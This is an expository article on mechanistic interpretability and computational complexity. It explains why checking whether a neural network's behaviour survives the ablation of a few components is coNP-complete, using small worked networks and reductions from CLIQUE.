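# Circuit robustness in neural networks: whether a behaviour survives the removal of components, how hard that is to check, and what redundancy means for interpretation

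## Networks as removable parts, and the complexity classes needed

A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, whose settings are learned from examples rather than chosen by a programmer. Circuit robustness means that some behaviour of the network, such as its answer to a particular input, survives the removal of a few units. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, where a standard way to find out what a part does is to remove it and see what changes. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) defined checking robustness as an exact computational problem and worked out how hard it is. Following their argument requires some knowledge of how networks can be treated as collections of removable parts, and of the theory of which problems a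 computer can solve in reasonable time.

### Neurons, ablation and circuits

The proofs concern the plainest kind of network, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is a stack of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number arriving from the layer before by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant of its own (the bias), and passes the total on if it is positive. Otherwise it passes on zero:

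output = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ + b)

The cut-off at zero is called ReLU, for "rectified linear unit". The last layer uses a step function instead, which turns the total into an output of 0 or 1. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) defined networks this way in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* to compare how hard different kinds of model are to explain, and Adolfi and colleagues adapted the definition. The 0/1 output simplifies little, because a trained yes/no classifier already decides by a threshold. The formal definition gives an output of 1 when the total is exactly zero, but the robustness and circuit proofs only work if the output in that case is 0.

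An MLP can be drawn as a graph with a dot for every neuron, a line from each neuron to every neuron in the next layer, and no lines within a layer. A line of weight zero has the same effect as no line. The size of the network is its number of neurons.

Ablation means removing a component by fixing its output, at zero unless another value is stated. In an MLP, fixing a neuron's output at zero has the same effect as deleting the neuron and all its connections, since zero times any weight adds nothing to the next layer. Experimenters often prefer to substitute the component's average output over many inputs, because some components never output zero in normal operation. Setting such a component to zero may change the network's behaviour because the value is unusual, rather than because the component is missing. Adolfi and colleagues accept this criticism but hold that removing components entirely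 can be justified in at least some cases, and their robustness problem concerns this kind of removal.

A circuit is a subset of the network's neurons together with all the connections among them. It is *sufficient* if it reproduces the behaviour with everything else removed. For example, a small network might have one input neuron, two middle neurons A and B, and one output neuron, with every connecting weight 1 and every bias 0. On input 1, A and B each output 1, so the output neuron's total is 2 and the verdict is 1. Ablating either A or B alone lowers the total to 1, which still gives verdict 1. Ablating both lowers the total to 0, which changes the verdict to 0. For this input, the input and output neurons therefore form a sufficient circuit with either A or B.

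The whole network is trivially a sufficient circuit, so researchers look for small ones. Much interpretability work relies on the hope that a large model carries out each of its capabilities through some small subnetwork. A circuit is locally sufficient if it matches the network on one given input or a finite list of inputs, and globally sufficient if it matches the network on every possible input.

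Large language models contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another, as well as MLPs. Experimenters often remove a whole head at a time from these models, and a whole filter from image models, so "component" has to cover more than single neurons. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits in current practice much as the small example above does, as graphs that connect the neurons of a trained model, including the outputs of its attention and MLP modules. The connections run from earlier layers to later ones.

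A network with 300 removable components has 2³⁰⁰ subsets of them, roughly 10⁹⁰, which is too many for any computer to check one by one. Complexity theory addresses whether a better method could avoid checking them all.

### P, NP, coNP and translating one problem into another

CLIQUE is the problem of deciding, given a list of people and a record of who knows whom, whether there is a group of k people who all know each other. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of a Meta employee who must find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. There are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and Fortnow reports that nobody knows a significantly faster algorithm.

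The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Checking whether a chain of acquaintances links two given people is in P. CLIQUE is also in P if k is fixed at 3, because there are fewer than n³ groups of three to check. When k is part of the input, checking every group of k takes up to about n^k steps, which is not polynomial because the exponent grows with k.

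NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. CLIQUE is in NP. Anyone who has found 300 mutual friends, however long the search took, can prove it by listing their names, which leaves only 44,850 pairs to check. A "no" answer has no such obvious proof, because showing that no group of 300 mutual friends exists seems to require accounting for every possible group of that size.

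The opposite question is whether *no* k people all know each other. A single group of k mutual acquaintances proves that the answer is "no", but no short proof is known for a "yes". Problems whose "no" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs make up the class coNP. The two versions of the question are equally hard to decide, because a fast algorithm for one also decides the other once its "yes" and "no" are swapped.

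Theorists compare problems by translating one into another. A polynomial-time reduction from problem X to problem Y is a quick procedure that turns every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. Marx's lecture slides, *Lower bounds for parameterized problems* (2014), use the example of INDEPENDENT SET, the search for k people none of whom know each other. Swapping acquaintances and strangers throughout the record translates it into CLIQUE. Any k people are all strangers before the swap exactly when they all know each other after it, so the answer stays the same.

 

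A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. CLIQUE is NP-complete, as are tens of thousands of other problems according to *Computational Complexity*. A fast algorithm for any one of them would yield fast algorithms for all of them. Similarly, a problem is coNP-complete if it belongs to coNP and every problem in coNP can be translated into it. Swapping the yes and no answers of an NP-complete problem always produces a coNP-complete one.

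Proofs of hardness run the translation from an old problem that is known to be hard to a new one. Adolfi and colleagues do this for small sufficient circuits by building a network out of a CLIQUE question. Say that Ana, Ben and Cleo all know each other, that Dan knows only Cleo, and that k is 3. The network has:

- one input neuron, which feeds four "person" neurons with bias 0;
- four "acquaintance" neurons with bias −1, each fed by the two people concerned;
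- one output neuron with bias −2, fed by all the acquaintance neurons.

Every connection has weight 1. On input 1, each person neuron outputs 1, each acquaintance neuron outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the output neuron's total is 4 − 2 = 2, so the verdict is 1.

A circuit of at most eight neurons can give the same verdict, because Ana, Ben and Cleo all know each other. The circuit needs three working acquaintance neurons, since two would leave a total of 2 − 2 = 0, which is not enough for the output neuron to fire under the stricter step rule. Adding the input and output neurons makes five, which leaves room for three people, and three acquaintances among three people form a clique. If Ben had known Dan instead of Cleo, any three acquaintances would have involved all four people, and the smallest sufficient circuit would have had nine neurons, one over the limit. The same construction works for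 any record and any k, with an output bias of −(k(k−1)/2 − 1) and a limit of k(k−1)/2 + k + 2 neurons. A fast general method for finding small sufficient circuits would therefore also solve CLIQUE quickly.

These hardness results rule out fast methods only if P ≠ NP, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. They also describe only the worst instances. *Computational Complexity* points out that even if P ≠ NP, programs could still work perfectly well on the problems people care about. Trained networks may or may not be among these easier cases.

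Some questions combine "exists" and "for all", such as "is there a circuit of at most 50 neurons that matches the network on every possible input?" These questions form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ when "exists" comes first and Π₂ᵖ when "for all" does. Theorists believe they are harder than NP, because checking a proposed circuit against every input is itself a coNP question.

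### Confining the explosion to one number

Describing running time only in terms of n hides an important practical distinction. Let p be a feature of the problem that may stay small, and compare an algorithm that takes 2^p × n steps with one that takes n^p. At p = 10 and n = 1,000, the first needs about a million steps, which a machine doing a billion steps a second finishes in a millisecond. The second needs 10³⁰ steps, which would take the same machine some 30 trillion years. Doubling n doubles the first algorithm's step count and multiplies the second's by 1,024.

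A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) with respect to p if some algorithm solves it in time f(p) × n^c, where c is a constant and f may be any computable function, however fast it grows. The running time may still grow exponentially or faster, but only in p. An example is VERTEX COVER, the problem of finding k people who include at least one member of every acquainted pair. An algorithm can pick any pair with neither member chosen yet. One of the two has to join the group, so it tries both possibilities and repeats the process from each. The group is full after k choices, so there are at most 2^k branches, each quick to check.

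No comparable trick is known for CLIQUE. Among n = 1,000 people there are about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of k = 10, and the running time of every known algorithm still has k in the exponent of n.

Comparing problems at this finer level requires a stricter kind of reduction, in which the new parameter depends only on the old one and not on n. Marx gives an example of a polynomial-time reduction that fails this requirement. A group of k people are mutual strangers exactly when the remaining n − k people form a vertex cover. When n is 1,000, this reduction turns a parameter of 10 into 990, and an algorithm that takes 2⁹⁹⁰ steps is impractical. Swapping acquaintances and strangers meets the requirement because it leaves k unchanged.

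W[1] is the class of parameterized problems that translate into CLIQUE, with k as the parameter, under the stricter rule, and CLIQUE is complete for it. A problem is W[1]-hard if CLIQUE translates into it under the same rule. Such a problem is not fixed-parameter tractable unless FPT = W[1], which theorists doubt. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption that once supported this doubt, was refuted in October 2026, but Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true. The class coW[1] is W[1] with "yes" and "no" answers exchanged, just as coNP is for NP.

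The network built from Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan also passes the stricter test, because it has four layers regardless of who knows whom, and the permitted size of the circuit depends only on k. Adolfi and colleagues therefore conclude that finding a small sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard even when the network is shallow and the circuit sought is small. Making the problem tractable requires limiting something other than depth and circuit size.

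Checking robustness requires the same search, to find out whether the network keeps a behaviour when some of its parts are removed. The behaviour is robust only if it survives every removal of the permitted size, so a single harmful removal shows that it is not robust.

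## What it means for a behaviour to survive removals

Adolfi and colleagues define robustness for a network M, an input I, a candidate set H of M's components, and a whole number k between 1 and |H|, the number of components in H. The network is *k-robust relative to H for I* if

M(I) = (M∖H′)(I) for every H′ ⊆ H with |H′| ≤ k.

M(I) is the network's output on the input I, and M∖H′ is the network with every component in H′ ablated. The behaviour survives if removing any k or fewer components of H leaves the output on I unchanged.

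We can illustrate this by adding a third middle neuron, C, to the small network from the previous section, which has two parallel middle neurons, A and B. C's connection to the output neuron has weight 0, so the output neuron's total is still A + B, and the verdict is 1 if A or B is positive (logical OR). On input 1, the verdict survives the removal of either A or B but not of both, so the network is 1-robust relative to {A, B} for that input but not 2-robust.

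C contributes nothing to this network's output, but it affects which removals count. Adolfi and colleagues consider only removals that keep every output neuron and leave at least one path from an input neuron to an output neuron. Without C, removing A and B would empty the middle layer and so would not count. The rule excludes trivial failures, such as turning a verdict of 1 into a 0 by deleting the output neuron, which show nothing about redundancy.

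### The choices in the definition

Whether a network counts as robust depends on which H the researcher picks. Relative to {A, C}, the same network is 2-robust for input 1, because B alone is enough to produce the verdict. A network that is robust relative to H is also robust relative to any subset of H, since every removal from the subset is also a removal from H, but it is not necessarily robust relative to a larger set. For example, a network may survive any three removals from one layer and still fail when a single neuron is removed from another. Adolfi and colleagues treat the case where H is the whole network as a separate problem. In that case, the researcher doesn't have to guess where the important components are, but has the largest possible number of removals to consider.

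Whether a behaviour survives removals also depends on what counts as one component. Niels and Iván, in a LessWrong post from a 2023–24 training programme for alignment researchers, describe a network in which one node performs a task perfectly and two others always output +1 and −1. The output node adds up all three. Removing either constant node alone spoils the answer, while removing both leaves it intact. The network is therefore not even 1-robust relative to the constant nodes if they count as separate components, but if they count as one component, removing it makes no difference. Niels and Iván use the example to argue against a measure of whether a circuit contains unnecessary parts, but it applies equally to robustness.

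Because the definition covers the removal of k or fewer components, a 3-robust network is also 2-robust and 1-robust, so each combination of network, input and candidate set has a single largest level of robustness. Checking it means testing the smaller removals as well as those of size k. With 20 candidates and k = 3, there are 20 single removals, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, or 1,350 ablated networks to run.

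So far the definition is local, because it concerns one input. Global k-robustness requires the same equality for every possible input, and a network with n input neurons that each take the value 0 or 1 has 2ⁿ possible inputs. The OR network has only two. On input 0 its verdict is 0 whatever is removed, so for that input it is 2-robust relative to {A, B}. Its global level is 1, the lower of its levels on the two inputs. A test on a thousand typical inputs is still local, and the global level can only be the same as the level the test finds or lower.

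### Breaking sets

A breaking set is a set of components whose joint removal changes the output. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the size of the smallest breaking set is always one more than the largest robustness level. If the smallest breaking set has b members, removing b − 1 or fewer components never changes the output, so the network is (b − 1)-robust. It is not b-robust, because removing the breaking set changes the output. In the OR network on input 1, the smallest breaking set is {A, B} and the largest level is 1. If removing a single component changes the output, the network is not k-robust for any k the definition allows. If H contains no breaking set, the largest level is |H|.

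The relation also holds globally, provided that "breaking" means changing the output on at least one input. Adolfi and colleagues also study a stricter search, for a single set of components whose removal changes the output on *every* input. No such set exists for the OR network, because no removal changes its output on input 0. Yet removing A and B breaks it on input 1, so it is not globally 2-robust. Failing to find a set that breaks every input therefore does not show that the behaviour is globally robust.

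### When a second removal undoes the first

It is tempting to assume that removing more components can only do more damage. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small network for which this is false. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six nodes:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0

XOR gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is the XOR of all six nodes. Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the network computes x₂.

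On the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the nodes v₂, v₃, v₄ and v₅ are all 1. The number of 1s is even, so the output is 0. Removing v₂ leaves three 1s, and the output becomes 1. Removing v₃ as well leaves two 1s, and the output returns to 0. So {v₂} is a breaking set and {v₂, v₃} is not. In general, a removal changes the output exactly when an odd number of the removed nodes had the value 1.

Larger sets can behave the same way. If H consists of v₁, v₂ and v₄, every removal of one or two nodes changes the output on some input, but removing all three never does:

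| Nodes removed | What the network then computes | Output changes when |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 0 | x₂ = 1 |
| v₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₁ = 1 |
| v₄ | x₁ | x₁ and x₂ differ |
| v₁, v₂ | x₁ | x₁ and x₂ differ |
| v₁, v₄ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₁ = 1 |
| v₂, v₄ | 0 | x₂ = 1 |
| v₁, v₂, v₄ | x₂ | never |

A check for k-robustness therefore has to cover removals of every size up to k. A researcher who tested only the removal of all three nodes would see no change and might call the behaviour 3-robust, when it is not even 1-robust. Testing only single nodes can miss failures that occur when several nodes are removed together. In the OR network, the behaviour on input 1 survives the removal of either A or B alone, but not the removal of both.

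The XOR network lacks monotonicity. A behaviour is monotone if any circuit that reproduces it still does so when more components are added. In the XOR network, v₁ alone reproduces the output, but v₁ and v₂ together do not. The OR network's output on input 1 is monotone. So is an output of 1 in any MLP without negative weights, because adding a neuron back can never lower the totals in later layers.

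When a behaviour is monotone, any set that contains a breaking set is also a breaking set, so testing the removals of exactly k components is enough to cover all removals of up to k. With 20 candidates and k = 3, this only reduces the number of tests from 1,350 to 1,140. With k = 20, it replaces more than a million tests with one, the removal of all 20 components.

Monotonicity can fail even without logic gates. Hadad and colleagues build XOR from two ReLU neurons, but they also give a simpler network that outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, with a separate node for each term. For a positive x, removing any one of the three nodes changes the output, while removing both ReLU nodes leaves it at x. Two components with opposite effects are enough to cause this. In a trained transformer, removing a component also changes the values that later components compute. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin,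 2026) gives this as the reason that the effect of removing a model's top-ranked components is not monotone in the number removed. An experimenter therefore needs a specific argument before treating a behaviour as monotone.

Monotonicity also determines whether breaking sets are the same as necessary circuits. Adolfi and colleagues define a necessary circuit as a set of components that has at least one member in every sufficient circuit. Such a set is always a breaking set, because if removing it left the output unchanged, the rest of the network would be a sufficient circuit containing none of its members. But a breaking set need not be a necessary circuit. In the XOR network, {v₂} is a breaking set, but v₁ is a sufficient circuit on its own and does not include v₂. A necessary circuit in that network must contain v₁ together with either both v₂ and v₃ or both v₄ and v₅, so the smallest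 ones have three members.

Hadad and colleagues prove that the two notions coincide when the behaviour is monotone. If a breaking set shared no components with some sufficient circuit, that circuit would remain intact after the removal. By monotonicity, everything left in the network would then reproduce the behaviour, so the set would not be a breaking set. Without monotonicity, a successful ablation shows only that the network as it stands depends on the removed components. Another circuit might produce the behaviour without them if other components were removed as well.

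### How close the output has to stay

Exact equality suits a network whose output is 0 or 1, but it can hide a large change. In the OR network, removing A halves the output neuron's total from 2 to 1 without changing its output. For networks with graded outputs, such as the scores a language model gives to each possible next word, exact equality is too strict, since almost any removal shifts the scores a little. The usual remedy is to let the ablated network's output differ from the original by at most a tolerance δ, as Hadad and colleagues do in defining their circuits. A robustness level for a graded output means little without its tolerance. If the OR network's output were the total itself, then on input 1 the network would not be 1-robust relative to {A, B} at δ = 0.5, but it would be 1-robust at δ = 1 and 2-robust at δ = 2.

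Many experiments instead compare an average over a test set, such as accuracy before and after a removal, which is a weaker comparison than the definition requires. A removal that corrects ten wrong answers and spoils ten right ones leaves accuracy unchanged, although the output has changed on twenty inputs. Adolfi and colleagues suggest graded output as a possible way to relax the hard problems they study, but note that it does not necessarily make them easier.

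### What replaces a removed component

The definition also doesn't state what value should replace a removed component's output. Later layers still need a number from that component, so the experimenter has to supply one. Adolfi and colleagues use zero. Other common choices are the component's average output (mean ablation) and its output on some other input, often one that calls for a different answer (resample ablation). A stricter test requires the model's output to survive every replacement value in a range.

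The choice can reverse the result even in the OR network. A and B each output 0 on input 0 and 1 on input 1, so their average is 0.5. The largest robustness levels relative to {A, B} are then as follows, with 0 meaning that a single replacement is enough to change the verdict:

| Replacement value | Level on input 1 | Level on input 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 2 |
| Mean (0.5) | 2 | 0 |
| Output on the other input | 1 | 0 |
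| Any value from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 |

On input 1, replacing both neurons with their mean leaves a total of 1, so the verdict stays the same even though neither neuron now carries information about the input. On input 0, replacing just one neuron with its mean adds a signal of 0.5, which flips the verdict to 1. Under zero ablation, the network is instead more robust on input 0 than on input 1.

Niels and Iván point out a related disagreement. If a group of components has a combined output that is constant but nonzero across a task's inputs, setting that output to zero is likely to do great damage, while resampling does none because it replaces the constant with itself. These results are compatible because zero ablation tests whether the network needs the output at all, while mean and resample ablation test whether it needs the output's variation across inputs.

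Besides possibly being an unusual value, zero is arbitrary, which is the standard objection to using it. Li and Subramani (2026) observe in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component.

One argument for setting removed components to zero is that a ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero whenever its total is negative, so zero is an ordinary value for many of the neurons in the proofs. Zero is also the right value for testing whether a smaller network, with the components actually deleted, would still work. The alternatives also involve arbitrary choices, since a mean depends on which inputs are averaged and a resampled value depends on which other input the experimenter draws.

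There is also evidence that the choice of ablation often makes little practical difference. Li and Subramani tested five language models of up to four billion parameters on six tasks, ranging from addition to science exam questions. They removed the circuit for each task and measured the drop in accuracy on that task and on each of the others. The drops under zero ablation and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. For circuits made of single neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the method used to find the circuits. These results compare average drops, but k-robustness is a claim about every small removal on a particular input, and two kinds of ablation can agree closely on average while disagreeing about many individual cases.

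*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) bears more directly on robustness because it concerns backup heads, attention heads that take over when others fail. It tested GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on completing sentences such as "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave a book to" with the right name. The ranking of candidate backup heads remained stable under four rules for replacing a head's output: zero, the mean, an activation drawn from another prompt or position, and random noise with the same mean and spread as the head's usual output.

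*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports much less agreement. The experimenters kept a circuit and replaced the rest of the network. The circuits scored accuracies between 0.14 and 0.68 when the replacements were mean values, and accuracy in the larger models collapsed almost completely when they were zeros. Resampling had suggested that circuits worked slightly better on the band of inputs they came from than on other bands. That advantage vanished under zero ablation and was not statistically significant under mean ablation, so the authors attribute it to the resampled values rather than to real specialisation.

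These results probably differ because the experimenters replaced different amounts of the network. Replacing nearly all of it gives the remaining components a very unusual input, so the exact replacement values matter a great deal. A test of k-robustness with a small k leaves most of the network running normally, so it should be less sensitive to these values, though the OR network shows that they can still matter.

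Requiring the output to survive a whole range of replacement values makes the test much less arbitrary. Hadad and colleagues let the replaced components take any values those components could reach on a continuous set of inputs. The circuits the team had found with zero or mean values passed this test in only 33% to 63% of cases, depending on the image dataset. Under certain conditions the stricter test also makes the behaviour monotone, meaning that a circuit that passes still passes when more components are added. If a circuit reproduces the output whatever values an outside component takes, it also does so when that component takes its true value, which is the same as adding the component to the circuit.

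This argument requires the range to contain every combination of values that the components can take separately. Otherwise it can fail, as it does in the XOR network when all the replacement values must come from one other input. There, v₁ alone still reproduces the output, because the replaced v₂ and v₃ agree and cancel, as do v₄ and v₅. A circuit of v₁ and v₂ does not reliably reproduce it, because v₂ now follows the present input while v₃ follows the other one. If the replacement values may come in any combination, v₁ alone no longer passes. Only circuits containing all of v₁ to v₅ pass, and they still pass when v₆ is added.

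A range contains infinitely many values, which cannot be tested one at a time, so Hadad and colleagues use software that can prove statements about all of them at once. Choosing a single fixed value avoids that difficulty, but it is still necessary to search through sets of components. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a breaking set of limited size for one input is NP-complete, whether the removed neurons are set to zero or held at another given value.

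## Why checking a single input is coNP-complete

Adolfi and colleagues use the name "ablation problem" for deciding whether a network has a breaking set of at most k neurons. A network is k-robust exactly when it has no such set, so checking robustness on one input is coNP-complete because the ablation problem is NP-complete. The ablation problem considers all removable neurons, whereas a robustness check can be limited to a smaller candidate set H. Allowing different choices of H does not make the general problem easier, because a method that works for every H must also work when H contains all the removable neurons.

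### One run of the network refutes robustness

To prove that a network with 1,000 candidate neurons is not 10-robust for a particular input, it is enough to name a breaking set of at most ten neurons. Anyone can check the set by confirming that its neurons belong to H and that removing them leaves a path from input to output, then fixing their outputs at zero and running the network once. If the output differs from the original, the proof is valid. A run takes about one multiplication and one addition per connection. Barceló and colleagues define MLPs with rational weights and biases, so the arithmetic can be done exactly, without rounding. "No" answers therefore have short proofs that can be checked quickly, which puts the problem in coNP.

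Proving that the network *is* 10-robust is much harder, because showing that one set of ten neurons is harmless leaves every other set of ten to check. Some networks allow a shortcut. For example, if the output neuron has a positive bias and no negative incoming weights, its total stays above zero whatever happens in earlier layers, so a verdict of 1 survives every removal. But no system of short proofs covers every robust network unless NP = coNP. Every other problem in coNP can be translated into this one, so such a system would also provide short proofs for those problems, including proofs that a list of Facebook users contains no group of 300 who are all friends with each other. Most theorists believe that NP and coNP differ. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because it implies P ≠ NP and nobody has proved the converse.

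The same asymmetry affects published experiments. A reader can confirm a reported breaking set with one run, but may have to repeat the whole search to confirm a report that none exists.

### A network that encodes CLIQUE

The other half of the proof must show that the ablation problem is at least as hard as a problem already known to be hard. Adolfi and colleagues again use CLIQUE, but they need a different network from the one they used for small sufficient circuits. The connecting weights in that network were all positive, so removing neurons could never raise a total. In the new network, removing the right k neurons has to switch the output on, so some neurons must suppress others.

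The example uses the same four people. Ana, Ben and Cleo all know each other, Dan knows only Cleo, and k is 3. The network has 18 neurons in five layers, with the drivers and inhibitors both in the second layer.

| Neurons | Incoming connections | Bias | Output on input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input neuron | none | none | 1 |
| 4 drivers, one per person | weight 1 from the input neuron | 0 | 1 |
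| 4 inhibitors, one per person | weight 1 from the input neuron | 0 | 1 |
| 4 switches, one per person | weight 1 from the person's driver, −1 from the person's inhibitor | 0 | 0 (total 1 − 1 = 0) |
| 4 acquaintance neurons, one per acquainted pair | weight 1 from the switches of both people | −1 | 0 (total −1) |
| 1 output neuron | weight 1 from every acquaintance neuron | −2 | 0 (total −2) |

When no component has been removed, each inhibitor cancels its driver, so all the switches are off and the verdict is 0. Removing a person's inhibitor turns on that person's switch, which represents choosing them for the group. An acquaintance neuron turns on only when both of its switches are on, because a single switch gives a total of 1 − 1 = 0. The output neuron counts the pairs of acquaintances in the chosen group, and its bias sets the threshold at three, the number of pairs among three people.

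The drivers supply the signal that the inhibitors cancel. A bias of 1 on each switch could supply the same signal, but then removing every inhibitor would empty the second layer, and the definition does not count removals that cut the input off from the output. The drivers keep the input connected to the output even when the group to be found is everyone on the record.

For a record with n people and m acquaintances, the network has 3n + m + 2 neurons and an output bias of −(k(k−1)/2 − 1). A thousand people with 20,000 acquaintances give 23,002 neurons, which a computer can write out quickly. The remaining step is to show that the answer is always the same for the record and the network.

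If k people all know each other, removing their k inhibitors turns on all k(k−1)/2 acquaintance neurons between them. The output neuron's total is then exactly 1, which changes the verdict from 0 to 1, so the k inhibitors are a breaking set.

Now suppose that removing k or fewer neurons changes the verdict to 1. No acquaintance neuron can output more than 1, so at least k(k−1)/2 of them must be on. Each is on only if the switches of both its people are on, and a switch stays off unless its inhibitor is removed. So at most k people have their switches on, and at least k(k−1)/2 pairs of them know each other. There must therefore be exactly k such people, and they must all know each other. Removing a driver, a switch or an acquaintance neuron can only turn something off, so it never helps change the verdict to 1.

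The count depends on the stricter step rule. If a total of exactly zero gave a verdict of 1, two acquainted pairs would be enough in the example. Removing the inhibitors of Ana, Cleo and Dan would then change the verdict even though Ana and Dan are strangers, and the network would no longer encode CLIQUE.

### One breaking set among 560 triples

The input and output neurons have to stay, which leaves 16 removable neurons. There are 16 ways to remove one of them, 120 ways to remove two and 560 ways to remove three. Only removals of inhibitors can raise the output neuron's total:

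| Inhibitors removed | Acquaintance neurons that turn on | Output neuron's total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | none | −2 | 0 |
| Ana's and Dan's | none | −2 | 0 |
| Ana's and Ben's | Ana–Ben | −1 | 0 |
| Ana's, Ben's and Dan's | Ana–Ben | −1 | 0 |
| Ana's, Cleo's and Dan's | Ana–Cleo, Cleo–Dan | 0 | 0 |
| Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's | Ana–Ben, Ana–Cleo, Ben–Cleo | 1 | 1 |

The network is 2-robust for this input but not 3-robust, and exactly one of the 560 triples breaks it.

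Removing neurons one at a time would reveal nothing about which three form that triple. All 16 single removals leave the verdict at 0 and the output neuron's total at exactly −2, so a more sensitive measurement would not help. Testing pairs helps a little, since four of the 120 pairs raise the total to −1, one for each acquaintance. But a pair can raise the total without being part of a breaking triple. Removing the inhibitors of Cleo and Dan raises it as much as removing those of Ana and Ben, yet no third removal added to Cleo and Dan changes the verdict. A hundred triples drawn at random would miss the breaking set about 84% of the time.

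With 16 neurons, a computer can try all 696 removals. A record of 100 people with 2,000 pairs of acquaintances and a single clique of ten gives a network with 2,300 removable neurons. There are about 10²⁷ sets of ten such neurons, and removing exactly one of those sets changes the output.

The inhibitors also make this behaviour non-monotone, because removing Ana's driver along with the three inhibitors returns the verdict to 0. A network without negative weights, in which no neuron can suppress another, can still encode VERTEX COVER. Let the input neuron feed one neuron per person, let each acquaintance neuron turn on only when the neurons for both of its people are on, as before, and give the output neuron a bias of 0. The verdict is now 1 as long as any acquaintance neuron is on, so a removal changes it only by silencing every acquainted pair. Removing a person silences all of that person's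 pairs, while removing an acquaintance neuron silences only one, so the smallest breaking set is as large as the smallest vertex cover. In the example it has two members, such as the neurons for Ana and Cleo. VERTEX COVER is NP-complete, so checking robustness is hard even for monotone behaviours. The translation from CLIQUE also shows hardness when k is small.

### Estimating the largest level

Adolfi and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even an estimate of the largest robustness level to within a constant margin of error, such as 10.

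If each person has several inhibitors, an estimate of the largest robustness level could reveal the exact answer. Suppose each person has 21 inhibitors instead of one, each with weight −1 to the person's switch, so the switch stays off until all 21 are removed. For Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan, the smallest breaking set grows from 3 neurons to 63, so the largest robustness level is 62. Now suppose the four people form a ring, in which Ana knows Ben, Ben knows Cleo, Cleo knows Dan, and Dan knows Ana. No three of them all know each other, so turning on three acquaintance neurons takes all four people. The smallest breaking set therefore has 84 neurons, and the largest level is 83. An estimate within 10 of the truth would be at most 72 for the first record and at least 73 for the second, which is enough to tell whether there is a clique of three. For a margin of error c, 2c + 1 inhibitors per person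 have the same effect.

Adding inhibitors increases the absolute difference in size between the two breaking sets, but the larger remains a third bigger than the smaller however many inhibitors each person has. This argument therefore does not rule out estimates accurate to within a given percentage.

The summary table in the paper by Adolfi and colleagues marks the optimisation version of robustness, which asks for the largest level, as open. This version has no fast exact method unless P = NP, because knowing the largest level also tells us whether the network is k-robust for every k. In the other direction, a method that answers the yes/no question for a single k can find the largest level in a few checks by repeatedly halving the range. With 16 candidates, the level is one of 17 numbers from 0 to 16, so five checks are enough.

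### The same question about inputs

A similar problem arises for changes to a network's input. Barceló and colleagues ask whether flipping at most k of a model's 0/1 inputs can change its output. Flipping inputs corresponds to removing neurons in the ablation problem, and the opposite question is whether the output stays the same under every change of k or fewer inputs. Barceló and colleagues note that earlier work on decision diagrams called this query "robustness".

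For MLPs, Barceló and colleagues prove that the flipping problem is NP-complete by a translation from VERTEX COVER. They give each person one input and build a network that outputs 1 if every acquainted pair has at least one member whose input is 1. For the four people, this condition is

(Ana or Ben) and (Ana or Cleo) and (Ben or Cleo) and (Cleo or Dan).

ReLU neurons can compute such formulas exactly. The neuron max(0, 1 − x) turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, and the neuron max(0, x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) outputs 1 only if all n inputs are 1. When every input is 0, the verdict is 0. Flipping Ana's and Cleo's inputs changes it to 1. No single flip is enough, because no single person belongs to every acquainted pair.

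The flipping problem is easy for simpler models such as perceptrons. A perceptron has no hidden layers, so each flip changes the total by a fixed amount, regardless of the other flips. Suppose the weights are 3, −5 and −2, the bias is 5, and the inputs are 1, 0 and 1. The total is 3 − 2 + 5 = 6, so the output is 1. Flipping the first input lowers the total by 3, flipping the second lowers it by 5, and flipping the third raises it by 2. Neither of the first two flips is enough alone, but together they bring the total to −2 and change the output. The smallest set of flips can be found by sorting the inputs by how far each flip moves the total towards the opposite output, then flipping them in order, largest first, until the output changes.

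The problem is still easy for a decision tree, although the effects of flips do not simply add up. Each branching point tests one input bit, and no path tests the same bit twice. An algorithm can therefore work upwards from the leaves, recording at each branching point the fewest flips needed to reach a leaf with the opposite verdict. To find this number, it adds one flip to the count for the branch that the current input would not take, then keeps the smaller of the two branches' counts.

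These results suggest that robustness is hard to check because the effects of removing different neurons can interact. If all the candidate neurons feed directly into the output neuron, their contributions add up as in a perceptron, and sorting them finds the smallest breaking set. In the CLIQUE network, the effect of removing Ana's inhibitor depends on which other inhibitors are missing. There are too many combinations to try, and sorting neurons by their individual effects doesn't help because removing any one of them alone leaves the output unchanged.

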